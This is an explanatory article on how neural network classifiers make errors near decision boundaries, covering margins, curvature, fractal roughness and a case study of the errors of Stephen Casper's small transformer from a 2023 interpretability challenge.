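# Where neural networks misclassify near irregular decision boundaries, and what the errors reveal

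## What are decision boundaries, margins and errors?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a pair of coordinates, one label from a fixed list. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's labels match those in a set of labelled examples, though the match is rarely perfect. The inputs that a trained network gets wrong form regions whose location, thickness and outline depend on both the rule behind the examples and how training went. Researchers therefore study the errors to predict where a network will fail and to infer from its failures how it was trained.

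A two-dimensional example is enough for most of the vocabulary. Take a square four units on a side, centred on the origin, and draw in it a closed wavy curve whose distance from the origin at angle θ is

$$r(\theta) = 1 + 0.2\cos 6\theta.$$

This curve is a circle of radius 1 with six bulges that reach out to radius 1.2 and six bays that cut in to radius 0.8. Points within the curve have the label "inside" and all others have the label "outside".

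### Two boundaries and the errors between them

The target rule is the function that assigns the correct label to every input. The true boundary, here the wavy curve, is the set of inputs where that label changes.

A trained network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) defines a label's decision region as the set of inputs where that label scores higher than every other. The learned boundary is the set of inputs where the network's output changes from one label to another. The two highest scores are tied at these inputs. The error set contains every input that the network and the target rule label differently.

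Suppose a network has learned a plain circle of radius 1. The error set then consists of six bulges that the network wrongly labels "outside" and six bays that it wrongly labels "inside". Each of these twelve patches is 0.2 thick at its widest and tapers to nothing where the circle crosses the true boundary. Their total area is 0.8, so if inputs are spread evenly over the square, the network misclassifies 5% of them.

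Errors can also form isolated regions. Suppose the target rule labels one more small disc "inside", with radius 0.1 and centre (1.6, 1.6), but the network labels it "outside". The whole disc then belongs to the error set. Its centre is 0.1 from the true boundary, which includes the disc's edge, but about 1.26 from the learned one. If instead the network labels such a disc "inside" and the target rule does not, the errors are close to the learned boundary and far from the true one. The phrase "near the boundary" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the true or the learned boundary.

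Islands are easy to see in the plane. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) shows a three-label network with one region in two pieces, a hole in that region, and odd bumps on the other two regions where the training data had outliers. Islands are harder to see when the inputs are photographs, because each photograph is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and any picture of that space is a thin slice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, point out that two points can belong to one connected region in the full space but to separate regions in a slice. For example, a horizontal cut through the legs of an arch shows two separate pieces, although the arch is connected at the top.

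Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) give some direct evidence from real image classifiers in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each network, they built 1,000 loops through four images with the same predicted label and tried to fill every loop with a surface that stays within that label's region. All 6,000 attempts succeeded, at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. The procedure can fail, since it left loops unfilled around a known hole in a control region once the hole was as large as the resolution.

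This is stronger evidence against tunnels through a region than against islands. In three or more dimensions, a surface can bend around a small ball with a different label, so a region with such a ball cut out would still pass the loop test. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a region has no islands, and an island in a two-dimensional slice is weak evidence of a real one.

In high dimensions, even a small error set can also be close to most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points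 on that sphere lay 1.25 apart. Some of this closeness is unavoidable, because Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model on this task that errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. In two dimensions, the same kind of network made no errors.

### Three quantities called "margin"

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) rightly criticizes the literature for using "margin" to mean several different measurements. Three quantities need separate names here.

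The output margin is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. It is negative exactly when the network misclassifies the input. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point of the learned boundary. Computing the distance to the true boundary, a third quantity, requires knowing the target rule.

The output margin, the input margin and the distance to the true boundary can differ widely at the same point. Suppose the network that learned the circle gives "outside" a score of 10(r − 1), where r is the distance from the origin, and "inside" a score of 0. The point (1.22, 0) lies just beyond the tip of a bulge. The network labels it correctly, with an output margin of 2.2 and an input margin of 0.22, but the true boundary is only 0.02 away.

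| Case | Correct label | Network's label | Output margin | Input margin | Distance to true boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.22, 0) | outside | outside | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| (1.22, 0), last-layer weights doubled | outside | outside | 4.4 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| (1.18, 0) | inside | outside | −1.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The second row uses an observation from Li and colleagues that doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the scores without changing any label. The raw size of an output margin is therefore of little use for comparing two networks. The third row moves the point inward by 0.04, across the true boundary. The network now misclassifies the point, but the input margin is nearly as large as before. A large input margin is evidence that small changes to the input won't change the label, but not that the label is correct.

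Within a single network, output and input margins often rank inputs similarly. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured this agreement in 32 image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. In place of the output margin, they used the gap between the two highest scores, which is always positive and, with only two labels, equals the size of the output margin. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was above 0.7 for most networks but ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, so the score gap is a usable stand-in for the input margin in some networks and a poor one in others.

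The exact input margin is intractable to compute for a deep network, so researchers estimate it. They either search for the smallest change that flips the label, which gives an upper bound, or divide the score gap by the length of its gradient (how fast the gap changes as the input moves). In the example, the division gives 2.2 / 10 = 0.22, which is exact because the score rises at a constant rate. Real networks' scores don't change at a constant rate, so this estimate can be well off.

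### Curvature and four kinds of irregularity

Curvature is how sharply a boundary bends at a point. For a curve in the plane, it is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. A straight line has curvature 0, and the learned circle has curvature 1 everywhere. The wavy curve has a curvature of 10 at the bottom of each bay, where the best-fitting circle has a radius of 0.1, and 5.8 in the opposite direction at the tip of each bulge, where the radius is about 0.17.

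In higher dimensions a boundary can bend differently in different directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, describe the standard approach: cut the boundary with a plane that contains the perpendicular at the point, and measure the curvature of the resulting curve. Turning the plane gives different values. The principal curvatures are the values along a special set of mutually perpendicular directions, which include the directions of most extreme bending. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 of them at each point. If F is the difference between the two tied scores, the bending along a unit direction u within the boundary has size

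$$\frac{|u^{\top} H u|}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert},$$

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is its matrix of second derivatives.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at every point. People usually report their average, the mean curvature, which can mislead because bends of opposite sign cancel. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point they measured. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their boundaries consist of flat facets, which have zero curvature, joined at creases, where curvature is undefined. Paiton and colleagues used a smooth activation function instead, so that the second derivatives needed to calculate curvature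 exist.

A boundary can be irregular in at least four ways, and curvature captures only one of them well:

- Strong bending: the boundary is smooth and its curvature is large but finite, as in the bays of the wavy curve.
- Corners: the direction of the boundary jumps. A square has zero curvature along its sides and no defined curvature at its four corners.
- Many thin pieces: the boundary is simple locally, but there is a lot of it. If straight stripes 0.01 wide alternate between two labels, the curvature is zero everywhere and yet every point lies within 0.005 of a boundary.
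- Fractal roughness: new wiggles appear at every magnification, as on a coastline. Curvature is then no help, and researchers use the box-counting dimension, which tracks how fast the number of boxes needed to cover the boundary grows as the boxes shrink.

Definitions of curvature differ in these cases. For their theorems, Fawzi and colleagues consider the largest ball on each side of the boundary that touches it at a given point without crossing it. They define curvature as one divided by the smallest radius of these balls across all boundary points. This gives 200 for the stripes, while the usual definition gives 0. A claim that errors occur "at high curvature" could therefore refer to tight bends in one paper and to boundaries that lie close together in another.

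### Training by gradient descent

Training starts from random weights. The network labels a small batch of examples, and a loss function turns its scores into one number that is large when the scores favour wrong labels. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$, where η is the step size. It repeats this with each new batch. Gilmer and colleagues ran a million such steps on their spheres, with 50 new examples in each. With two labels, the usual loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output margin. This formula includes neither the input margin nor the distance to the true boundary. At the point (1.22, 0), doubling the last-layer weights cuts the loss from about 0.105 to 0.012 without moving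 the learned boundary. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes more generally that training usually optimises the boundary at the network's output, which need not produce a large margin in input space.

### Where errors come from

Some networks cannot represent the target rule, whatever their weights. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions on the activation function and the arrangement of layers, every decision region is connected if no hidden layer is wider than the input. Such a network with two inputs would have to miss the separate disc or connect it to the wavy region by misclassifying points between them.

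Too little data is a separate problem, since many boundaries fit a small sample equally well. Gilmer and colleagues show this with a simpler network, whose boundary between the spheres is always an ellipsoid with 500 axes. The network learned a perfect boundary from a stream of fresh examples, but when they limited it to a million examples, well over half of the axes were too long or too short. Even then, it made no errors on 20 million test points.

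How much data a network needs depends on how regular the true boundary is. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*, proved limits that apply to every learning method. In one family they studied, the boundaries vary, roughly, mainly along a few directions. When the dimension is fairly large, the lowest achievable error for this family is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about eight times the data. For more complex families of boundaries, the error falls more slowly as examples are added.

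A network with enough capacity and data may also fail to reach the best fit. The simplest case is training that stops too early, for example while the learned boundary is still a circle without the wave. A less obvious case is a loss that rewards something other than correct labels. Gilmer and colleagues started training their ellipsoid network from weights that gave no errors. The average loss kept falling, but within 1,000 steps their search was finding errors.

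The last source is noisy labels. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) notes that most of the commonly used benchmark datasets contain wrong labels, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). A network flexible enough to fit a mislabelled point may surround it with a separate region that doesn't exist in the target rule. Consistent with this, *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) counted the separate regions on planes through three randomly chosen examples and found more in networks trained on corrupted data. Noise in the test labels, by contrast, makes even a network that follows the target rule perfectly appear to make errors.

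The network may have learned a circle instead of the wave because it was too simple, had too few examples, trained too briefly, or had labels noisy enough to blur the bulges. The error set would look the same in each case. Telling these causes apart requires changing one of them, for example by using a larger network, more examples, longer training or cleaner labels, while holding everything else fixed. Repeating the training is an easier first check. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) reports that learned boundaries vary less from run to run when the training sample is larger, and that this variability rises with test error. Scarce data is therefore a plausible cause if the bulges appear in some runs but not others, while something the runs share is the more likely cause if they all produce the same circle.

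## What happened when a small transformer learned a rule with curved boundaries?

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a small trained network as a puzzle. The network labels pairs of integers 0 or 1, and the task was to recover from its weights the rule Casper had used to label the training examples. He wanted a hard test for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by analyzing its internal computations, on a problem that the interpreters hadn't picked. The puzzle is also convenient for studying errors because the target rule is now public and there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so one picture can show every error.

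Both integers, x and y, run from 0 to 112. Casper trained the network on half of the 113 by 113 pairs and kept the other half for testing.

The network is a one-layer transformer. Its input is a sequence of three tokens (symbols from a fixed list): x, y and a constant marker. The network replaces each token with a learned list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. Eight attention heads then copy information about x and y into the marker's position, in proportions that depend on the tokens. Finally, a layer of 1,024 simple units, called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the result, and the network computes scores for 0 and 1 from it.

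### The secret rule

Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, gives the rule as a short program that keeps a running total z:

1. Set z to 0.
2. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
3. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
4. Round x^1.5 down to an integer, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
5. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
6. Output 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

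Step 2 takes effect on one side of the quartic curve y = x⁴/40,000, and step 3 on one side of the fourth-root curve y ≈ 24.5 x^(1/4). Step 5 depends on the straight line y = 133 − x.

Step 4 depends only on x. Casper's picture has x on the vertical axis, so each row has a single value of x, and step 4 produces horizontal stripes. Their spacing is irregular because x^1.5 grows at a changing rate. The remainder is 4 in every row from 26 to 31, but in rows 35 to 42 it is 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 0.

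Two nearby rows show how the steps combine. For x = 40, x^1.5 is about 252.98, which rounds down to 252 and leaves a remainder of 4, so step 4 adds −1. For x = 42, x^1.5 is about 272.2, which rounds down to 272 and leaves a remainder of 0, so step 4 adds −5.

| Row | y | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Final z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 40 | 0–61 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
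| x = 40 | 62–64 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x = 40 | 65–112 | +3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x = 42 | 0–62 | 0 | −2 | −5 | +5.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| x = 42 | 63–77 | 0 | 0 | −5 | +5.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x = 42 | 78–112 | +3 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Row 40 therefore changes label once, between y = 64 and y = 65. Row 42 has label 0 up to y = 62, label 1 from y = 63 to y = 77, and label 0 again from y = 78.

Under the rule, 43 of the 113 rows have a single label, 50 change label once and 20 change twice. Of these 90 changes, 74 lie on the two curves and 16 on the slanting line.

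### About 180 errors

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who won the prize for this puzzle in May 2023, ran the network on every pair and found that it labeled 98.6% of them correctly and made about 180 errors.

The accuracy on the test half is less clear, because there are two reported figures. Casper's announcement gave 97.27%. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn later learned that this figure is based on assuming a perfect score on the training half, which puts all the errors in the test half and makes its error rate twice the overall rate. A reader who evaluated the network reported 99.7% on the training half and 97.5% on the test half. The totals are similar, at about 174 and 179 errors, but in the reader's version roughly 20 of the errors are on pairs that the network had trained on.

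From looking at the picture, without counting errors, Casper observed that the network's mistakes seem to lie only near the curved boundaries and that it learned the irregular stripes well. Casper wrote that the reason "remains unsolved".

The boundaries here bend sharply almost nowhere, so the observation does not show that errors happen where a boundary bends sharply. The quartic curve is tightest near x = 17, where its radius of curvature is about 16 cells. By row 40 the radius is over 500 cells, several times the width of the grid. The fourth-root curve's radius never falls below about 33 cells. Over most of their length, both curves are close to straight lines running at an angle to the rows. The slanting line would be the natural comparison, since it also crosses the rows but has no curvature. Neither Casper nor the researchers who reverse-engineered the network reported separately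 how many errors fall along it.

### Two filters joined by an AND

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first replaced the attention heads' weights on x and y, which normally vary from input to input, with their averages over the grid. The simplified network still gave the same label as the original for 92.9% of pairs.

This made the rest easier to analyse. With fixed attention weights, the vector at the marker's position is a constant plus a vector that depends only on x plus a vector that depends only on y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found two directions in the 128-dimensional space that carry most of the information about the label. Along each direction the network adds one stored number for x to one stored number for y, and what matters is whether the sum exceeds a threshold. They called each of these comparisons a filter. The network outputs 1 when

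$$a_1(x) + b_1(y) > t_1 \quad \text{and} \quad a_2(x) + b_2(y) > t_2.$$

The MLP carries out the "and". The four lists of stored numbers, with their two thresholds, reproduce 91.5% of the original network's labels.

They tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces values inside the network with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the account is right. If only the side of the threshold matters, replacing one above-threshold value with another should not change the predicted label. When they made every permitted replacement at once, the original network scored 94.1% and the simplified one 88.8%. They describe this score in one place as agreement with the intact network and in another as accuracy against the true labels. The first reading is more plausible, because one of the milder tests scored 99.3%, above the intact network's accuracy.

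On either reading, this is good evidence about how the network labels most of the grid but weak evidence about its errors. A score of 94.1% leaves about 750 cells unexplained, roughly four times as many as the network gets wrong, so the account could be right about the mechanism and still explain none of the 180 errors.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn predicted that the simplified network would fail where a filter's sum is close to its threshold, and a plot of its errors looked as they expected. But the original network correctly labels at least 750 of the more than 900 cells that the simplified one gets wrong, so the plot mostly shows errors introduced by fixing the attention weights.

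They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in compressed form and filled in the test cells by interpolation, without learning the secret rule.

### A cutoff for each row

Two months later, Rick Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, set out a different account, partly to explain why the errors lie where they do. On this hypothesis the network stores, for each x, the value of y at which the row changes label. In row 40 the stored cutoff is 64.5. The network subtracts the cutoff from a number that stands for y and outputs 1 if the result is positive:

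$$c(y) - 64.5 > 0.$$

If the code c(y) were exactly y, or exactly proportional to y on a matching scale, the network would label every value in the row correctly. Goldstein proposed that the learned code is only roughly proportional to y. A value such as 66 might then get a code slightly below 64.5, and the network would mislabel it. The network would still label values far from the cutoff correctly, because small errors in the code can't move them across it.

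In a later, longer analysis of the trained network, Goldstein reports that the network never makes mistakes in rows with a single label, makes some in rows with one label change, and tends to make more in rows with two.

The first of these findings is the most informative. The errors lie near places where the label changes as y changes. If they depended on distance to the true boundary, the 43 single-label rows should be full of them too. Those rows contain 4,859 cells, or 38% of the grid, and many of these cells lie right next to the boundary as drawn in the picture. For example, row 48 is all 0 and row 49 is all 1, so each of their 226 cells touches a cell with the other label.

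The finding about rows with two cutoffs is harder to interpret. These rows have twice as many places where the model can err as rows with one cutoff, so we would expect more errors per row even if each cutoff were equally hard. Goldstein gave no counts, so we can't check whether errors per cutoff also rise.

Goldstein picked out four of the network's 1,024 MLP units. With all the others switched off, these four gave the same label as the full network on 98.7% of pairs. One unit favours label 1 across whole rows. The other three favour 1 towards the right of a row, 0 towards the left, or 0 towards the right. Each unit is active only in certain rows, and the label changes where their contributions balance. The four units match the network much more closely than the two filters do, but they disagree with it on the remaining 1.3%, about 166 cells, which is nearly as many as there are errors.

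Goldstein also found that the network treats x and y differently. A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a value from an internal vector, was trained at the marker's position after the attention layer. It recovered x 100% of the time but y only 78% of the time. One attention head appeared to carry much of the information about y. Letting that head vary normally while fixing the other seven raised agreement with the original network from 92.9% to 97.1%, and freeing one more head raised it to 98.9%. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected the variation in attention to be little more than noise that the network had learned to tolerate, but Goldstein's figures suggest that it helps place the cutoffs.

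### The noise experiment

For a more direct test, Goldstein built a transformer by hand. It stores one number for each y and 26 for each x, and it reproduces the secret rule on every pair. Building it showed that the original hypothesis was incomplete, because a single kind of cutoff did not work for rows with two changes. Goldstein had to store separate cutoffs depending on whether the region beside a change runs to the edge of the grid or stops at another change.

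Goldstein then added random noise to the code for y. Errors appeared near the boundaries, as in the trained network. Goldstein called the comparison "unscientific" and the result "a mixed bag", because many of the errors looked similar to the trained network's but one area clearly did not.

The experiment shows that a poorly ordered code for y is enough to produce errors near the cutoffs. It is much weaker evidence that such a code caused the trained network's errors, because any network that compares a noisy code with a cutoff will fail first near the cutoff. This made the broad pattern of errors almost guaranteed.

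The hypothesis does make two sharper predictions. Noise in the code for y should cause errors along the slanting line as well as the curves, since each is a list of cutoffs. Because every row uses the same code for a given y, a badly placed value should also cause errors in the same column across several rows. Both predictions could be checked against the existing picture, but Goldstein did not report doing so.

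Another comparison slightly lowered Goldstein's confidence. A linear probe trained to predict the network's final label from the vector after attention was right for 85.2% of pairs in the trained network and 75.5% in the hand-built one. Changing how the hand-built network combines x and y raised its figure to 84.0%, but this change came after the mismatch was known, so the closer agreement is weak evidence.

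### How different are the two accounts?

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation differs less from Goldstein's than it first appears to. The condition a(x) + b(y) > t is the same as b(y) > t − a(x), which compares a code for y with a cutoff stored for row x. Each of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's filters is therefore a row-by-row cutoff in Goldstein's sense, provided that b(y) rises or falls steadily with y. The two explanations still differ on how many such comparisons there are, how the network combines them and whether the variation in attention matters.

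Rows 38, 39 and 44 could help decide between the two explanations, because each goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 as y increases. Row 38, for example, is 0 only from y = 53 to 60. Two filters joined by an "and" can't produce this pattern if both codes for y are well ordered, because each filter then selects one end of the row and their overlap is a single unbroken stretch. Goldstein's units can produce it by adding a strong vote for 1 at the far right to a vote for 0 that starts earlier. If the network gets these rows mostly right, either two filters aren't enough or the codes for y aren't well ordered.

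Passing a causal test doesn't settle such a question. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the same network. Strict causal criteria still allowed many incompatible explanations. Casper's network is far larger, so more than one account of it could plausibly pass.

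Results from other small models do support Goldstein's main idea, an imperfect code for order. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items, each with its own token. When the model did best on unseen pairs, the items' embeddings lay roughly along a line in the right order. The output margin grew with the distance between two items in the order, so the closest comparisons were the least secure even when the model got everything right. Items in the middle of the order were also bunched together, so equal steps in rank were not equal steps in the code.

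Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, come closer to testing whether flaws in such a code cause errors. They trained a small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence, and repeated the training with four random seeds. The model learned one vector for each number from 1 to 1,000. On two-number inputs, most errors occurred when the larger number came first and the gap between the numbers was small.

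They then tried to predict which of these pairs the model would get right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the numerical gap scored 0.979, and a measure calculated from the numbers' positions along the model's learned order direction scored 0.993. The gap accounts for most of the predictability, but the learned positions add some, as one would expect if the code is slightly uneven. This task differs from Casper's and has no curved cutoffs.

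The same work gives a reason to be cautious about Goldstein's probes. Hindupur and colleagues' probe read a number's value off its vector very accurately, but its direction was poorly aligned with the one the model uses for comparison (a cosine similarity of 0.216, where 1 means identical). So the fact that Goldstein's probe recovers y only 78% of the time suggests, but doesn't show, that the model's comparison relies on an equally inaccurate code.

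### Why stripes can be easy

No experiment has tested why the network found the irregular stripes easy. What follows is reasoning from how the network takes its input.

Each x is a separate token with its own embedding, so at the start of training, 40 and 41 are as unrelated as two arbitrary words. A rule that depends on x alone is a table with 113 entries, and training can set each entry without changing the others. Each row has about 56 training cells. When all the cells in a row have the same label, the network can fill in the hidden ones by looking up x and ignoring y.

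Work on categorical data supports the lookup part of this argument. A one-hot code represents a category as zeros with a single 1, and choosing an embedding for a token is equivalent to using such a code. *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (2024) argues that a network with one-hot inputs can reproduce the output of a network that uses any other encoding of the same category. *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (2016) points out that neural networks in their general form assume some continuity, and that one-hot codes are a common way around this. For a network that instead receives x as an ordinary number, the stripes would probably be the hard part, since spectral bias favours slowly varying functions.

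Shuffling the numbers 0 to 112 and renaming every token accordingly, in both the x and y positions, scatters neighbouring cells, so the curves vanish from the picture. If the embeddings start out as independent random numbers, as is usual, only the names change in training, and the expected number of errors stays the same. The bending of the curves as drawn therefore can't be what makes those cells difficult for this network. The label still depends on x and y together after the shuffle.

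That dependence is hard to learn because very few cells carry information about it. Neighbouring rows can differ completely, as rows 48 and 49 do, but neighbouring columns are nearly identical. The 90 changes are spread over 112 pairs of adjacent columns, so an average pair differs in less than one cell. Columns 64 and 65 differ only in rows 40 and 47. Half of all cells are hidden during training, so the network has at most a few examples, and sometimes none, that separate one value of y from the next. One should expect such data to produce a code for y that is right in outline but wrong in detail. This would also explain why Goldstein's probe recovered x much more reliably than y.

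Missing data alone would therefore cause some errors at the cutoffs. A simple method could use the true order of y, treat each row separately and place each cutoff midway between the nearest training cells with different labels. With half the cells hidden at random, it would average two thirds of an error per label change, or about 60 errors in all. The network makes about 160 to 174 errors on the test half. Scarce data could plausibly explain about a third of them, and a poor code for y might explain the rest. If the network does make about 20 errors on training cells, missing data can't explain those.

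The order of learning may matter too. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on text first learn interactions that involve few tokens, then continue to improve on those that involve more. A stripe depends on one token and a cutoff on two. If Casper's network learned in the same order, its cutoffs were still improving when training stopped. Goldstein suggested training it longer to see whether the codes became smoother, but did not report a result.

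### Measurements that nobody has made

No one has published a count of the errors by local curvature, or even separate counts for each curve and the slanting line. The network and the rule are both public, so counting the errors would take little work. If the slanting line has as many errors per change as the gently bent parts of the curves, curvature is not the explanation.

No replication of the challenge seems to have appeared by December 2026 either. Everything known about the error pattern comes from one network trained once on one random half of the grid. Retraining on the same half with a new seed would show which errors recur, and training on a different half would show which of those depend on the cells left out of training. Changing the encoding would test the lookup argument directly. If the argument is right, a network that receives x and y as ordinary numbers should blur the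 narrow stripes and do relatively better on the curves.

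## Why do errors gather along the boundary, and what does roughness add?

When a network takes coordinates as inputs and its learned boundary roughly follows the true one, its errors fall close to the true boundary because they are the points that lie between the two. How much of the input space counts as "close" varies between tasks. It depends on how long the boundary is, how sharply it bends and, for a fractal boundary, how rough it is.

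### The band argument

Suppose every point of the learned boundary is within a distance e of the true boundary. The points within e of the true boundary form a band 2e wide, with the true boundary running along its middle.

Neither boundary enters the unshaded regions, so the correct label and the network's label are each constant within any one of these regions. The network is therefore either right everywhere in a region or wrong everywhere in it. If it labels at least one point correctly in every unshaded region, all its errors lie in the band.

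The condition about labelling one point correctly excludes missed islands. Suppose a network reproduces the wavy curve from the first example perfectly but labels the whole small "inside" disc, of radius 0.1, "outside". With e = 0.02, the part of the disc within 0.08 of its centre lies beyond the band, and the network mislabels all of it. The network can't create false islands far from the true boundary, because their edges would be parts of the learned boundary more than e from the true one.

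The area of the band limits the area of the error set. The wavy curve is about 8.16 units long. As long as e is less than the curve's smallest radius of curvature, 0.1, the band's area is exactly 2e times the curve's length, because on each bend the band gains as much area on the outer side as it loses on the inner side. The band therefore covers about 2% of the square, which has area 16, for e = 0.02 and about 1% for e = 0.01. For any smooth boundary, the band's area shrinks in proportion to e once e is small.

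This is only an upper limit. The plain circle of radius 1 is almost 0.2 away from the wavy curve at its farthest, which allows errors on up to 20% of the square, but it misclassifies only 5%. The error is smaller because the band has its full width everywhere and covers both sides of the true boundary, while the errors fill only the gaps between the two curves.

The same reasoning works in higher dimensions, with surface area in place of length, but a thin band can then hold nearly all of the space. In the plane, 2% of a disc of radius 1 lies within 0.01 of its edge. In 500 dimensions, over 99% of a ball of radius 1 lies within 0.01 of its surface. Knowing that errors are near the true boundary therefore does little to locate them in a space like that of Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. The error rate also depends on the share of inputs that fall in the band, which can differ greatly from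 the band's share of the volume.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, used Hermann Weyl's classical formula for the volume of such bands to estimate the size of a network's learned boundary. On several image tasks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across the whole picture) were less accurate when their boundaries were larger, though the relationship was less stable for fully connected networks. The result fits the idea that a larger boundary creates more places for errors to occur. But it concerns the learned boundary, which could be needlessly long in a badly trained network even if the true one is short.

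The band argument also doesn't explain the errors of Casper's transformer. It describes where errors can occur, but not why that network makes none in its single-label rows. It also relies on a distance between inputs, which a network that reads integers as separate tokens lacks at the start of training.

### What curvature costs a network built from straight pieces

How small e can be depends partly on the shapes the network can produce. ReLU networks compute continuous functions made of linear pieces, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit contributes one hinge, a line along which the function can change slope. The learned boundary therefore normally consists of straight segments and can turn only where it crosses a hinge.

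A straight segment can't follow a curve exactly. Take an arc of length L and constant curvature k, and join its ends with a chord. The arc is part of a circle of radius 1/k and spans an angle kL at the circle's centre. The area between arc and chord is the area of the circular sector minus that of the triangle inside it:

$$\frac{kL-\sin(kL)}{2k^2}\approx\frac{kL^3}{12}.$$

The approximation holds for short arcs, because sin x is close to x − x³/6 when x is small. The widest gap between arc and chord is about kL²/8.

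A regular octagon inscribed in the unit circle leaves out 10% of the circle's area, and a regular 16-sided polygon leaves out 2.5%. Doubling the number of sides halves the side length L, which divides the area lost per side by eight. With twice as many sides, the total loss falls to a quarter. The widest gap also falls to about a quarter, from 0.076 to 0.019.

A slightly larger octagon, whose sides each cross the circle twice, does better than an inscribed one, misclassifying an area equal to only about 4% of the disc. The larger size reduces the error along each side, but doubling the number of sides still divides the total error by about four.

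If all the segments have the same length, the formula predicts errors in proportion to curvature. On the wavy curve, the bottoms of the bays have curvature 10 and the tips of the bulges 5.8, so the bays would have about 1.7 times as much error per unit of length. But a network can use shorter segments where the boundary bends more. To minimize the total area, the number of segments per unit of length should grow with the cube root of the curvature. The error per unit of length then grows with the cube root too, and the bays would have only 1.2 times as much as the tips. Training isn't guaranteed to find this arrangement, but high curvature is a weaker predictor of errors in a network whose segments are distributed this way.

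The number of segments depends on the network's size and depth. A straight hinge crosses a closed convex outline at most twice, so a one-hidden-layer network needs at least four units to produce an octagon's eight corners. In a deeper network, each layer applies its own hinges to the previous layer's output, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the number of linear pieces can grow rapidly with depth.

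### Box-counting dimension and the uncertainty exponent

The chord formula needs a curvature, which a fractal boundary doesn't have. The band argument still applies, but the band shrinks more slowly as e falls.

To measure how slowly, cover the boundary with boxes of side e and count how many are needed. A smooth curve in the plane needs twice as many boxes each time their side is halved. A rougher curve needs more than twice as many, because smaller boxes pick up detail that larger ones had hidden. If the number N(e) grows like e to the power −d, then d is the box-counting dimension:

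$$d=\lim_{e\to 0}\frac{\log N(e)}{\log(1/e)}.$$

In a space of dimension D, each box has volume e to the power D. Multiplying this by the number of boxes gives, up to a constant factor C, the volume of the band:

$$C\,e^{-d}\times e^{D}=C\,e^{a},\qquad a=D-d.$$

The number a is the uncertainty exponent, which Grebogi and colleagues introduced in 1983 to study systems that can settle into more than one final state. A final state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If a starting point is known only to within e, the outcome is uncertain whenever the point lies within e of a basin boundary. The uncertain share of starting points shrinks like e to the power a. Predicting the final state from the starting point is also a classification task, whose true boundary is the basin boundary.

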